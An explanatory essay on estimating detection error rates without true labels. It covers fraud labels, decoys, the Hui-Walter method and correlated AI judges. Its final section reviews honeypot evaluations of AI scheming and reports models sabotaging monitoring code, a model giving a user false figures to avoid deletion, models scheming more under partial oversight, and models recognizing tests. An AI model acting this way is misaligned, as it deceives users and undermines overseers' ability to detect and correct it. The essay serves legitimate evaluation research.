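Real payment records are confidential, so most researchers have to test their methods on other data. A simulation removes the problem of unknown labels because the program assigns the labels itself. CardSim, the Federal Reserve's simulator, generates artificial card payments and matches them to published statistics on payments and fraud. A researcher can hide some of the labels and check whether a correction recovers the right answer. But the published statistics describe only recognized fraud. If unrecognized fraud looks different, a simulator built on those statistics won't contain it.

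Tittelfitz's results show how a simulation can mislead. He also tried the methods on simulated card payments from another program, where cleaning with the detector's own scores worked about as well as the vote. Testing only on that simulation would have given no reason to avoid cleaning with the detector's own scores, a method whose reported false-positive rate on Amazon's accounts was zero.

Public collections of real data have other weaknesses. *FDB* (Grover, Li and colleagues, 2022) brings together nine datasets on fraud and abuse so that researchers can compare detectors on the same cases. The share of bad cases ranges from 0.18%, in a set of European card payments, to 34%, in a list of web addresses. Grover and colleagues acknowledge that most of the sets omit or scramble details that matter a great deal in practice, such as email addresses. Some sets had no dates, so the researchers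 added random ones. For one set, they took internet addresses from a list of known attackers and mixed in randomly generated addresses, which they labeled harmless. A detector could do well on that set by telling real addresses from invented ones.

Researchers who study label errors usually treat the labels in public data as correct, then hide or change some of them. Tittelfitz hid 30% of the fraud labels, mostly recent ones, to imitate delay. In *On the intrinsic robustness to noise of some leading classifiers*, Le Baher, Lemaire and Trinquart (2020) studied which detectors cope best with bad labels, for the telephone company Orange. They could not use Orange's own fraud records, because too many of the true labels were unknown, so they used 14 public datasets, on subjects that include phishing and mushrooms, and flipped labels at random, at the same rate for both classes. That is a fair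 test of whether a detector tolerates random errors, but the errors fraudsters cause are not random, because fraudsters look for the kinds of payment that detectors miss.

### Paying for better labels

A bank can also collect the missing labels. It can approve a small random share of the payments it would normally decline, then wait to see which are reported as fraud. In the example, approving 5% of the 1,790 flagged payments would let through about 90, of which about 40 would be fraud. If people report 60% of frauds, as before, the bank would pay for 40 frauds, get labels for 24 and still measure a precision of 27%. The bank would do better to ask cardholders whether they made these payments, and it can ask about declined payments too.

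Checking only the suspicious cases can correct the measured precision and false-positive rate but leave sensitivity wrong. Suppose investigators look into all 1,310 payments that the detector flagged but the records call legitimate, and correctly identify the 320 frauds among them. Measured precision rises to 45% and the false-positive rate falls to 1%, and both figures are now right. But measured sensitivity rises from 80% to 87%, because the bank now knows of 920 frauds, of which the detector caught 800. True sensitivity is 80%, because there were 80 more frauds that the detector missed and nobody reported.

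To find some of those, investigators have to examine payments that neither the detector nor a customer has questioned. There are 98,090 such payments, and a random sample of 1,000 would contain no fraud about 44% of the time. Investigators are more likely to find fraud if they target the payments that came closest to being flagged. If 50 of the 80 missing frauds are among the closest 2,000, checking a random half of that group would turn up about 25, each representing two frauds. This works only if the investigators choose at random within the group, and they would learn nothing about the 30 frauds outside it. Le Baher and colleagues point out that such manual review is very costly.

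### From chargebacks to decoy alarms

Cardholders complain about payments that the detector approved as well as those it flagged, so a bank gets some evidence of what its detector missed. A decoy's owner rarely gets such evidence, because there is usually no one to report that a quiet session belonged to an intruder. Outside evidence sometimes arrives, such as a ransom demand or missing money, which is one reason to score decoys by their consequences.

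Tittelfitz's result applies to decoys almost unchanged. Scoring every decoy alarm as an attack is circular, and is an extreme case of using a detector to clean its own labels. Software that predicts which quiet sessions were hostile would cause the same problem if it were trained on past decoy alarms.

Weighting is harder to apply to decoys. A large bank can audit thousands of payments to estimate how often people report fraud, and repeat the audit when conditions change. A company with 20 decoy alarms a year can't estimate what share of real intruders its investigations confirm. If it assumes one in four, it would count three confirmed intruders as 12. But investigators probably confirm clumsy intruders more often than careful ones, so the average rate would be too high for careful intruders, who matter most.

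Selective labels are easier to avoid with decoys than with payments. A bank that approves suspicious payments to learn more about them loses money on the fraudulent ones. A defender who lets a suspicious visitor carry on inside a well-isolated honeypot risks much less, and may see the visitor do something that an innocent person would not. Throwing the visitor out at the first alarm is safer if real machines are within reach, but then, as with a declined payment, the defender never finds out what would have happened next.

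An employee who opens a decoy "Payroll" folder is in much the same position as a cardholder who disputes a purchase. Both know their own intent and have a reason to give an innocent explanation. The bank can ask the shop for its delivery records, but the security team has only the access log and records of the employee's other network activity that day.

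## Two tuberculosis tests and error rates without a reference standard

Medical researchers often have to judge a new test without knowing for certain who is ill. They usually compare it with an older test and treat the older test's results as correct. If the new test detects an ill patient whom the older one missed, they count that detection as a false positive, much as happens when a decoy catches an intruder whom analysts can't confirm.

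This happened with melioidosis, a bacterial infection. Researchers in Thailand rejected an antibody test because its specificity was only 73% when they scored it against laboratory cultures. Lim, Wannapinij and colleagues (2013), in *Using a Web-Based Application to Define the Accuracy of Diagnostic Tests*, reanalyzed the data without treating any test as perfect. They estimated that the cultures found only about 62% of infected patients and that the antibody test's specificity was about 95%.

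The method behind this kind of reanalysis goes back to *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests* (Hui and Walter, 1980), which shows how to estimate the error rates of two tests at once without treating either as the truth.

### A school district and a sanatorium

Hui and Walter's example compares the newer Tine test for tuberculosis with the Mantoux test, which was then the standard. Both are skin tests on the arm, and a hard swelling above a set size after 48 hours counts as positive. The results came from two earlier studies, one in a school district in the southern United States and one at the Missouri State Sanatorium.

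| Result | School district | Sanatorium |
|---|---|---|
| Both tests positive | 14 | 887 |
| Only Mantoux positive | 4 | 31 |
| Only Tine positive | 9 | 37 |
| Both tests negative | 528 | 367 |
| Total | 555 | 1,322 |

Hui and Walter estimated from these counts alone that the Mantoux test had a sensitivity of 96.6% and a specificity of 99.3%, and that the Tine test had a sensitivity of 96.9% and a specificity of 98.4%. They also estimated the base rate of tuberculosis at 2.7% in the school district and 71.7% in the sanatorium.

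Much of the information about the tests' error rates comes from the people on whom they disagreed. In the school district nearly everyone was healthy, so a disagreement usually meant that one test had given a false positive. By the estimates, between eight and nine of the nine people who were positive only on the Tine test were false positives. In the sanatorium most people were ill, so a disagreement usually meant that one test had missed a case. The Tine test had probably missed about 29 of the 31 people who were positive only on the Mantoux.

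### Six counts and six unknowns

Each column of the table has four counts that add up to a known total, so only three are free to vary. One population therefore gives three independent counts, but there are five unknowns: two sensitivities, two specificities and a base rate. A second population gives three more independent counts. If the tests have the same error rates in both populations, the second adds only one unknown, its own base rate, which makes six independent counts and six unknowns.

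Equal numbers don't guarantee a solution, but here the algebra works. For each test, let its discrimination be sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is how much likelier an ill person is than a healthy one to test positive. The equation for a single test's alarm rate then becomes

positive rate = false-positive rate + base rate × discrimination

The second equation concerns excess agreement, meaning how much more often both tests are positive than they would be if their results were unrelated. In the sanatorium both were positive for 67.1% of people, against the 48.5% that unrelated results would give, an excess of 18.6 percentage points. In the school district the excess was 2.4 points. If the tests make their errors independently, they agree more than chance only because both respond to the illness, and

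excess agreement = base rate × (1 − base rate) × Mantoux discrimination × Tine discrimination

Subtracting the school's positive rate from the sanatorium's cancels the false-positive rate. It leaves the difference in base rates times the discrimination, which comes to about 0.66 for each test. Multiplying the two tests' differences together gives 0.435. Dividing each excess agreement by that number cancels the discriminations as well. With *s* for the school's base rate and *m* for the sanatorium's:

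s(1 − s) / (m − s)² = 0.024 / 0.435 = 0.055

m(1 − m) / (m − s)² = 0.186 / 0.435 = 0.426

These two equations give base rates of 2.7% and 71.7%, and the error rates follow from these. If the two base rates were equal, m − s would be zero and the method would fail.

A second solution fits the counts equally well. It swaps the healthy and the ill, which gives base rates of 97.3% and 28.3% and means both tests are nearly always wrong. Hui and Walter exclude it by assuming that the standard test is better than chance.

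### Whether the tests erred independently

Hui and Walter had one outside check on the model's estimates, because the sanatorium study had also given both tests to 362 patients with culture-proven tuberculosis. The Mantoux test missed 3.0% of them and the Tine test 3.3%, close to the model's estimates of 3.4% and 3.1%. The agreement is encouraging, but these patients came from the same study as the sanatorium data, and the check covers only misses, not false positives.

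It matters because independence was a doubtful assumption here. Hui and Walter considered it reasonable for tests with unrelated bases, such as an X-ray and a blood test, but the Mantoux and Tine tests both measure the skin's reaction to tuberculin, an extract of the tuberculosis bacterium. *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests* (Obradović, 2022) gives tuberculin tests as an example of tests that are likely to share errors. A patient whose immune system reacts weakly may test negative on both, and the model will tend to count that patient as healthy. The cultures don't depend on the skin's reaction, so they would have exposed a large number of shared misses, but with 362 patients they could not rule out a difference of a percentage point or two.

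Error rates also depend on where the researcher sets the cutoff and on who takes the test. In *Comparison of Mantoux and Tine Tuberculin Skin Tests in BCG-Vaccinated Children*, the same two tests disagreed for 13% of 1,512 children who had received a tuberculosis vaccine, which can cause a skin reaction. The tests disagreed for 2% of people in the school district and 5% in the sanatorium.

### Two decoys on two networks

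A company could copy the design by placing a fake password and a decoy folder on both its public servers and its office network. It would count the sessions on each network that set off both decoys, only one, or neither. It could then use the same equations to estimate each decoy's sensitivity and specificity and the share of hostile sessions on each network, without establishing any visitor's intent.

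Finding enough hostile sessions is harder than finding two networks with different base rates. *Evaluating Diagnostic Tests With Near-Perfect Specificity* plans a trial of a tuberculosis test for cattle and calculates that the method needs about 50,000 samples to estimate a sensitivity of 70% to within five percentage points. If one office session in 10,000 is hostile, 50,000 sessions would contain about five hostile ones.

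Equal error rates are harder to defend, because most hostile visitors to a public server are simple programs that try everything, while an intruder on the office network may be a careful person with a stolen password. *Diagnosing diagnostic tests* (2005) simulated a test whose sensitivity differs between two populations and found that the estimate is closer to the sensitivity in the population with more disease, because most of the ill people are there. The company's estimate for careful intruders would therefore mostly reflect how well the decoys work against crude programs. An adversary can also make the error rates differ by learning to recognize the decoys on only one network. Comparing January with June on a single network has the same weakness, since attackers may have learned to recognize the decoys in between.

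*Hui and Walter’s latent-class model extended to estimate diagnostic test properties* relaxes the assumption that error rates are the same in every population, letting them vary around a shared average. This makes sense for a disease that affects many herds of cattle, but a company with two networks has little evidence of how much the rates vary.

*Online Performance Estimation with Unlabeled Data* (Slote and Lee, 2024) applies Hui and Walter's method to machine-learning classifiers and proposes using an algorithm to split the data in two when there is only one natural population. With decoys, this could easily make the estimates worse, because an algorithm that sorts sessions by behavior may put bold intruders in one group and cautious ones in the other. The decoys' sensitivity would then differ between the groups.

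Independence is the assumption an adversary is most likely to break. An intruder who realizes that the password is fake will probably distrust the folder too. Harmless visitors can also break it, because a vulnerability scanner may set off both decoys every time it runs. The method has no definition of hostility, so its estimates describe how well the decoys detect whatever sets them off together. On a network with more scanners than intruders, that may be scanning by the company's own security software, and the estimates could be precise but wouldn't measure how well the decoys detect intruders. The company can avoid this by excluding known scanners from the count.

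With two decoys and two networks, a goodness-of-fit test can't check for independence, because six adjustable unknowns will usually match six counts exactly, whether or not the independence assumption is true. Slote and Lee's statement that such a test can easily check for independence therefore doesn't hold in this case.

### Counting the attackers nobody caught

Capture-recapture shows more plainly how shared errors mislead. Ecologists developed it to count animals they couldn't see all at once. They catch some fish, mark them, release them and later catch a second sample. If half of the second sample has marks, the first catch was probably about half of the fish in the lake. In general,

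estimated total = first catch × second catch / number caught both times

*Fishing for phishes* (2007) applied the method to two lists of phishing sites, the fake websites that criminals use to steal passwords. With two decoys, the first catch is everyone who sets off the first decoy, and the second catch is everyone who sets off the second. The method is then the Hui-Walter model for decoys that never give false alarms.

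Suppose that 100 attackers enter a network. Sixty are naive, and each decoy catches a naive attacker with a probability of 0.9. The other 40 are skilled, and each decoy catches them with a probability of 0.1. On average:

| | Naive | Skilled | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Caught by the first decoy | 54 | 4 | 58 |
| Caught by the second decoy | 54 | 4 | 58 |
| Caught by both | 48.6 | 0.4 | 49 |
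| Caught by neither | 0.6 | 32.4 | 33 |

The defender sees that each decoy caught 58 attackers, including 49 that both caught, and estimates a total of 58 × 58 / 49, or about 69 attackers. Each decoy appears to have a sensitivity of 84%, since it caught 49 of the 58 attackers that the other caught. In reality there were 100 attackers, and each decoy's sensitivity was 58%. The defender believes that about two attackers got past both decoys, when 33 did, nearly all of them skilled. The usual 95% confidence interval would have an upper limit of about 72, because it allows for chance but not for a wrong assumption.

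The decoys make their errors independently within each group, but not when the groups are mixed, because an attacker who set off the first decoy is 93% likely to be naive and so will probably set off the second. Statisticians say the decoys lack conditional independence. Two tests have this property if, once someone's true status is known, one test's result doesn't help predict the other's. *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models* (Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues, 2023) describes the medical equivalent, in which severe cases are easier for every test to detect, so the tests agree about them and miss the same mild ones.

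A second network with the same mix of naive and skilled attackers would not reveal the mistake, because the Hui-Walter equations would fit both networks perfectly with a sensitivity of 84%. A third decoy with the same catch rates might raise suspicion. It would catch about four new attackers and bring the number caught to 71, more than the estimated total of 69.

Phishing data show how much missed cases can differ from detected ones. Moore and Clayton (2010), in *How hard can it be to measure phishing?*, studied companies that banks hire to get fake websites removed. Sites that a company knew about lasted 13 hours on average, while sites impersonating its client banks that only a competitor had found lasted 112 hours.

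The estimate can also be too high. Suppose 100 equally skilled attackers meet two decoys in turn, and each decoy catches 60% of those who reach it. The first decoy catches 60, and the security team removes 30 of them before they reach the second. The second decoy catches 42 of the remaining 70, including 18 whom the first had caught. The formula gives 60 × 42 / 18 = 140 attackers, which is 40 too many. A defender who doesn't know how the two decoys' catches are related can't tell whether the estimate is too high or too low.

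### Analysts and AI models as raters

With three tests, one population is enough, because it supplies seven free counts for seven unknowns. Walter and Irwig worked this out in 1988 and applied it to three radiologists who had examined 1,692 asbestos workers for thickening of the lining around the lungs. They warned against assuming that a senior clinician is always right. In Lim and colleagues' reanalysis, treating the first radiologist as always right gives the other two sensitivities of 52% and 60%. The model instead gives them sensitivities of 63% and 74%, and gives the first radiologist only 75%.

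Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, had already provided a method for any number of raters and more than two possible answers. A security company could use it on analysts who each label the same sessions as malicious or harmless:

1. Take the majority verdict on each session as a provisional answer.
2. Use the provisional answers to estimate how often each analyst makes each kind of mistake.
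3. Recalculate the probability that each session is malicious, giving more weight to the more accurate analysts.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

The weighting can overturn a majority. Suppose half of all sessions are malicious, one analyst has a sensitivity and specificity of 90%, and two others have 60% for both. If the first calls a session malicious and the other two call it harmless, her verdict multiplies the odds by 9 and each of theirs divides them by 1.5. The odds that the session is malicious are then four to one, or an 80% chance.

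Multiplying the odds like this is correct only if the analysts make their mistakes independently. Suppose five analysts review 1,000 sessions, of which 50 are hostile. In 30 of these the intruder left malicious software, and all five analysts notice. In the other 20 the intruder used a stolen password and ordinary tools, and only the fifth analyst notices. Because the first four all miss the same 20 sessions, Dawid and Skene's method will count only 30 hostile sessions. It will rate those four analysts as perfect and treat the fifth analyst's 20 additional correct detections as false alarms.

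AI developers now use panels of language models as raters, and these have shared blind spots too. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge how one sentence bears on another, for instance whether it follows from it or contradicts it. The reference standard was the majority view of 100 people. A standard formula converts the average correlation between the models' errors into a number of independent votes:

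effective votes = number of judges / (1 + (number of judges − 1) × average correlation)

The correlation was 0.39, so the nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent voters, and adding more similar models could not raise that above about 2.6. Their majority verdict was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model and about 94% for nine independent judges of the same quality. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong about 9% of the time. Dawid and Skene's method and other weighting schemes closed at most 11% of the gap to independent voting, even when Kohli gave them the correct answers to learn from. Some of the shared "errors" may be defensible readings, since Kohli deliberately included sentences on which people disagree, but the panel did little better on a separate task of choosing between two answers.

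Newer models make fewer errors, but their errors overlap more. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on choosing the better of two answers. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and all three were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would be. Adding five weaker models to a panel of six strong ones raised the number of effective votes from 1.9 to 3.8, but the larger panel's majority verdict was slightly less accurate than that of the three strong models alone.

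*Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) proves that when a hidden factor influences every judge, a method that assumes independence can remain worse than the best possible method however many judges are added. *AGORA* (2026) points out that Dawid and Skene's model sorts cases into classes, although the quality it measures may be a matter of degree. Hostility may also be a matter of degree, if employees range from careless to nosy to dishonest.

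### What it costs to drop independence

Statisticians can add the dependence to the model, but the unknowns soon outnumber the counts available to estimate them. Four tests in one population supply 15 free counts for nine unknowns. Letting every pair of tests share both misses and false alarms adds 12 unknowns, for a total of 21. *Diagnosing diagnostic tests* concludes that if researchers drop independence altogether, neither more tests nor more populations will solve the problem. They have to specify in advance which tests are related, and how.

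The data are a poor guide to whether tests make errors independently. In *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones (2024) simulated about half a million studies of four tests, two of which tended to miss the same patients. They then fitted a model that assumed independence and applied three common checks. The checks identified the related pair only 10% to 12% of the time and wrongly flagged the two unrelated tests 50% to 65% of the time. The model typically overestimated the related tests' sensitivity by about nine percentage points, and in some settings by as much as 40. Its 95% intervals contained the true sensitivity in only about 18% of studies, and in about 5% of the largest ones, because more data narrowed the intervals around the wrong value.

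Keddie and colleagues are more optimistic. They let a hidden trait, such as the severity of the illness, raise or lower each patient's chance of testing positive on several tests at once. This reduces precision so little that they recommend it even when researchers aren't sure the tests are related. But they simulated data that fit their most general model, in which one of the five tests was independent of the rest. A defender would need a similarly independent source of evidence, such as a customer who finds stolen data for sale, because a third decoy would probably miss the same skilled intruders as the first two.

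Another option is to report a range. Obradović reexamined a widely used rapid test for COVID-19 that appeared to miss 15.4% of infections when researchers scored it against a laboratory test. He assumed, from other studies, that the laboratory test finds 90% of infections and gives no false positives. Of 100 infected people, the laboratory test would find 90, and the rapid test would miss about 14 of those. The rapid test might also miss all ten that the laboratory test missed, for a total of about 24. It can't have caught many of those ten, because few people were positive only on the rapid test. Obradović concludes that the rapid test missed between 20% and 23.9% of infections, whether or not the two tests share errors.

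This reasoning suits decoys well because they raise so few alarms. Suppose investigators confirm 50 intruders, 40 of whom set off the decoy, and ten other decoy alarms remain unexplained. If investigations find half of all intruders and never accuse anyone wrongly, there were 100 intruders and the decoy caught between 40 and 50 of them. Its sensitivity is therefore between 40% and 50%, even though it caught 80% of the confirmed intruders. If the defender knows only that investigations find between a quarter and three quarters of intruders, the range widens to between 20% and 75%.

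Sun, Van Baelen and colleagues (2020), in *Partial identification and dependence-robust confidence intervals for capture-recapture surveys*, do the same for hidden totals, and used their method to estimate how many people inject drugs in Brussels. The researcher has to state a plausible range for the odds ratio, which here is how many times higher the odds of setting off the second decoy are for attackers who set off the first. In the example of 100 attackers, the decoys caught 67 different people, nine of them only on the first decoy and nine only on the second, so

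estimated total = 67 + odds ratio × (9 × 9) / 49

| Assumed odds ratio | Estimated attackers |
|---|---|
| 1 (independent) | 69 |
| 5 | 75 |
| 20 | 100 |
| 50 | 150 |

The true odds ratio is about 20, so a defender who allowed for values from 1 to 5 would exclude it, even though that range might seem cautious. Johndrow, Lum and Manrique-Vallier (2016), in *Estimating the observable population size from biased samples*, suggest estimating only the number of individuals whose chance of capture exceeds some threshold, rather than the full total. This would give the defender a better estimate of the number of naive attackers but no estimate of the number of skilled ones.

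Attackers whose role is known provide information that no reanalysis of existing data can. With about 320 of them, a defender could measure a sensitivity of 70% to within five percentage points, without the 50,000 samples that Hui and Walter's method needs. Hossain and colleagues likewise recommend using a small set of trusted answers to find out which mistakes AI judges share. A defender would have to hire testers who behave like real intruders, since testers who resemble only the naive attackers would produce a sensitivity estimate of 90%.

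A defender could correct the original estimate by running trials with both naive and skilled testers. If the trials show that each decoy catches 90% of naive attackers and 10% of skilled ones, the only mixture that produces catches of 58, 58 and 49 is 60 naive attackers and 40 skilled ones. But the estimated total depends heavily on the rate for skilled attackers. If the trials put this rate at 5%, the total would be 136, and at 20% it would be 82. A defender could not distinguish between these rates from a trial in which two of 20 skilled testers set off a given decoy.

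## Honeypots for scheming in Google's code

It is much easier for an AI developer to create an attacker whose role is known than for a company to hire one, because the developer often only has to tell a model to pursue a secret goal. *Realistic honeypot evaluations for scheming propensity* (May 2026) describes how Google DeepMind did this to check honeypots for its Gemini models. Propensity here means how likely a model is to scheme when nobody has told it to.

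Earlier tests at DeepMind looked at capability. In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*, Phuong, Zimmermann and colleagues measured two kinds of reasoning that they think a model would need to scheme. Testers can measure a capability by asking the model to use it, but a model's propensity to scheme is harder to measure because asking it to scheme would spoil the test.

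### Real work on safety code

DeepMind drew its tasks from software that its researchers use to study and monitor AI models. The tasks closely resemble work that models already do inside the company. In the code-review version, a model must check a series of commits (saved changes to a program), fix bugs and suggest improvements. In the coding-agent version, the model gets a programmer's usual tools and a job such as adding a feature. It works on an isolated copy so that nothing it does affects the real software.

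The task itself provides the opportunity to scheme, because a model that works on safety software could weaken it and pass the change off as part of the job. The researchers didn't plant any weaknesses in the code. In one task, the commits include an upgrade to the model that Google uses to detect scheming. A Gemini model that realized the code monitors models like itself, and that had something to hide, would have a reason to undermine the upgrade, while any other model would just review it.

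Nobody needs to open a decoy folder, so opening it is enough to raise the alarm. A model that reviews safety code has to read and change it, so the alarm has to depend on what the change does and also on why the model made it, because an honest mistake can weaken a monitor as much as sabotage can. DeepMind accepted a less clear signal than an ordinary decoy gives in exchange for a test that looks like real work because the task is nearly real.

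DeepMind tested Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, 3.0 Pro Preview and 3.0 Flash. In some runs it added "agency" text, which encouraged the model to think about its own situation or to pursue goals with determination. In others it added a hidden goal, such as securing legal personhood for language models.

| Added to the prompt | Result |
|---|---|
| Nothing | None of the three models schemed |
| Agency text, no hidden goal | Only 3.1 Pro Preview schemed, and only with two of the ten versions of the text |
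| Hidden goal and agency text | 3.1 Pro Preview schemed more often than without them, on every honeypot |

Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview needed less encouragement to scheme and was more willing to play a role and take risks, while 3.0 Pro Preview often ignored the goal it was given. Across models and prompts, scheming was most common on tasks involving code for monitoring models like the one under test. There is no reason for clumsy mistakes to cluster where a model has most to gain, so this pattern is some evidence that the graders were detecting more than bad programming.

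The models seldom mentioned that they might be in a test. When they did, the cause was usually the added goal or agency text and rarely the coding tasks themselves. The tasks came from real work, so one would expect them to raise little suspicion, but DeepMind counted only the suspicions that models voiced without being asked. A model was also more inclined to scheme if it thought the testers wanted to see whether it could, or that they expected it to try to preserve itself.

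### Models told to scheme

The models with a hidden goal are model organisms, and they serve the same purpose as the hired attackers in the Tularosa study. If a model told to pursue a secret goal never sabotaged the code, a clean result from an ordinary model would be weak evidence, because the task might have offered no usable opportunity for sabotage or the graders might have failed to recognize it. DeepMind's model organisms did scheme, and the graders noticed, so the honeypots work at least some of the time.

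The honeypot's sensitivity is hard to estimate because the experimenter doesn't know whether the model organism adopted the hidden goal in its prompt. Suppose it sabotages the code in 30 of 100 runs. If it adopted the goal in all 100, the sensitivity is 30%. If it ignored the goal in 60 runs, as 3.0 Pro Preview might have done, only 40 runs involved a hostile model and the sensitivity is 75%.

A more serious objection is that a prompted schemer may not resemble one whose goals arose in training. The prompted model is told its goal in plain words, which it may treat as an order or a part to play, and which can make it suspect a test. A model that had picked up a hidden goal in training would have no such text to react to, and it might be patient enough to pass up an opportunity that looked risky. If so, sensitivity measured on prompted models will be too high, just as it is when a company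 hires testers who resemble only its naive attackers. The measurement could instead be too low if models pursue assigned goals half-heartedly, but careful schemers are the ones a developer most needs to catch.

Researchers can approximate a real adversary more closely by training a model to have a bad disposition. *AuditBench* (2026) provides 56 models with hidden behaviors and compares auditing tools by how much each helps an automated investigator uncover them. In an Anthropic experiment, a human auditor working with an automated one examined five models, three of which the company had trained to commit sabotage. The human auditor put the chance of hostility above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each of the two harmless models. Random guessing would have classified all five correctly one time in 32. But the automated auditor alone exposed only one of the three saboteurs, even though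 they did not try to hide what they were doing.

Training the behavior into a model removes the telltale instruction from the prompt, but the researchers still chose the behavior and taught it on purpose. They would need a confirmed example of a model that went wrong by accident to learn how closely the trained model resembles one.

### What makes the organisms scheme more

*AutoHoney* presents a program that generates honeypots automatically. Its developers deployed the honeypots in four codebases in real use and tested several leading models as model organisms, introducing a conflicting goal through the system prompt (standing instructions given before any request), planted documentation or cues in the code. The researchers varied one factor at a time and found that whether the model had a goal, how severe a threat it faced and how broad its task was each strongly predicted how often it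 schemed, while urgency had little effect.

The choice of goal hardly mattered, since promoting mechanical pencils, campaigning for the environment and finding money for libraries all produced substantial scheming. Models presumably have no existing goal of promoting mechanical pencils, so the organisms were probably acting on whatever goal the text contained. This makes organisms easy to produce, but it weakens them as evidence about models that nobody has given a goal. It is also a practical worry, because an outsider might give a model a goal by planting text in a company's documentation.

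In *SchemeArena*, Ruan, Nair and colleagues (2026) also found that goals matter. They tested five models, including OpenAI's o1 and o4-mini, in 400 simulated workplaces, and giving a model an explicit long-term goal raised scheming more than anything else they varied. They still found some scheming with every added factor switched off, which seems to conflict with DeepMind's result.

Part of the explanation may be how they chose the scenarios. They ran four models on each candidate scenario, giving each model a long-term goal and a hint to pursue it. One of the four, Qwen3-32B, also judged the runs, and they kept a scenario only if the judge found scheming in at least one run. That favors scenarios that provoke scheming or confuse the judge. If the judge wrongly found scheming in 5% of harmless runs, a scenario in which no model schemed would still have a 19% chance of being kept. The tasks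 may also have been harder to finish honestly than intended, since human raters scored their solvability at only 2.7 out of 4. The results are useful for comparing conditions, because the same scenarios appear in each, but they don't estimate how often models scheme in ordinary work.

Hopman and colleagues (2026) built four settings that they had not selected in this way. Each gave the model a chance to protect itself, gain resources or guard its goals, and most conditions were run 100 times. Without added text, the models schemed in almost no runs, even when the incentives were strongest. The exception was Gemini 3 Pro Preview, which schemed in 3% of runs in a test where it had to summarize a budget. It identified deleting itself as the cheapest option on the list, and gave the user false figures.

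The three cases are too few to say much about Gemini in particular. The true rate could be anywhere from about 0.6% to 8.5%, and a difference between three in 100 and none in 100 could easily be due to chance (p = 0.25). Changing the setup of the budget test had much larger effects.

| Gemini 3 Pro Preview in the budget test | Runs with scheming |
|---|---|
| No added text | 3% |
| Text from earlier evaluations, written to encourage agency | 91% |
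| Text from Comet, a commercial AI browser | 59% |
| Comet text, one file-editing tool removed | 7% |
| Comet text, all tools removed | 63% |
| Comet text, threat of deletion removed | 3% |
| Comet text, the model's summary no longer decisive | 7% |
| Comet text, all incentives low | 1% |

Most text from other commercial products left the rate close to zero. But the Comet result means a developer can't assume that only testers write prompts that lead to scheming.

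The two rows about tools are the most informative. If removing the editing tool reduced scheming by taking away the means, removing every tool should have reduced it too. A model with a stable goal would behave more consistently. Hopman and colleagues conclude that the scheming didn't come from a robust underlying goal, and that a low scheming rate in one setup gives little assurance that the rate will be low in a slightly different one.

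In both studies, telling models about oversight sometimes increased scheming. Hopman and colleagues saw this in some cases when they told the model that the user would read the spreadsheet later. Judging by the model's written reasoning, the sentence reminded it that it could change the spreadsheet first. Ruan and colleagues found that several models schemed more when told that someone was monitoring their actions but not their reasoning. They think such models may treat partial oversight as one more constraint to work around. That would be strategic behavior, whereas Hopman and colleagues describe something closer to word association. Both explanations predict an increase, so the rates alone can't settle which is right.

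### What a clean result rules out

None of the Gemini models schemed in DeepMind's honeypots without added text. How much that should reassure anyone depends partly on the number of runs. Suppose a model would take the bait in a share *p* of runs, and each run is independent. The probability of seeing nothing in *n* runs is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that probability falls to 5%:

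(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small values of *p*, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

upper bound ≈ 3 / n

If the true rate were above this bound, the chance of a clean result would have been less than one in 20. A hundred clean runs give a bound of 3%, and 1,000 give 0.3%. Hopman and colleagues ran one of their settings only 50 times, so a zero there is compatible with a rate of up to 6%.

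The test may also miss some attempts. If it catches only a share *s* of them, the rate of detected attempts is p × s, and the bound becomes

upper bound ≈ 3 / (n × s)

With 1,000 clean runs and a sensitivity of 30%, the true rate could be as high as 1%. For a model that gets a million such opportunities a month, that would mean up to 10,000 attempts a month. The sensitivity estimate usually comes from model organisms, so the bound may be wrong if they don't resemble real schemers.

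Independence matters as much here as it did for pairs of tests. *Improving Petri scheming audits with environment blueprints* reports 160 audits in which another AI simulated a workplace and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had a chance to sabotage code. There were no clear cases of sabotage, which would put the bound at 1.9% if the audits were independent. But they came from 16 scenarios, each run ten times. If the model always behaved the same way within a scenario, there would be only 16 independent observations and the bound would be about 17%. If the correlation between runs of the same scenario were 0.3, the formula for counting the effective votes of AI judges would give about 43 effective audits and a bound of 7%. New scenarios would therefore lower the bound much faster than more repeats of old ones.

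Grading can also lower the sensitivity. In those audits, AI agents filtered the transcripts before any person read them and, according to the write-up, may have discarded some real cases.

The bound fails completely for a model that always recognizes the test. Such a model would behave well in every run, however badly it behaved elsewhere, so *s* is zero and the formula divides by zero. The table shows how the bound weakens as a model recognizes the test more often, assuming the test is perfect except that a scheming model behaves well whenever it recognizes the test.

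| Share of runs in which the model recognizes the test | Upper bound after 1,000 clean runs |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.3% |
| 50% | 0.6% |
| 90% | 3% |
| 99% | 30% |
| 100% | None |

If a model recognizes half the tests, the bound only doubles, and the developer can make up for it with more runs. If it recognizes 99% of them, the developer would need 100,000 runs to get back to 0.3%, and if it recognizes all of them, no number of runs would be enough.

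AISI's tests of four Claude models show how hard it is to know which row applies. *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of April 2026* (2026) reports that AISI gave the models research work in 270 simulated scenarios and found no unprompted sabotage. If a model worked through each scenario once, and the runs were independent, the bound on its sabotage rate would be 1.1%. One model, Opus 4.7 Preview, spontaneously mentioned being tested in 21.7% of these runs. Excluding those runs would raise its bound only to about 1.4%.

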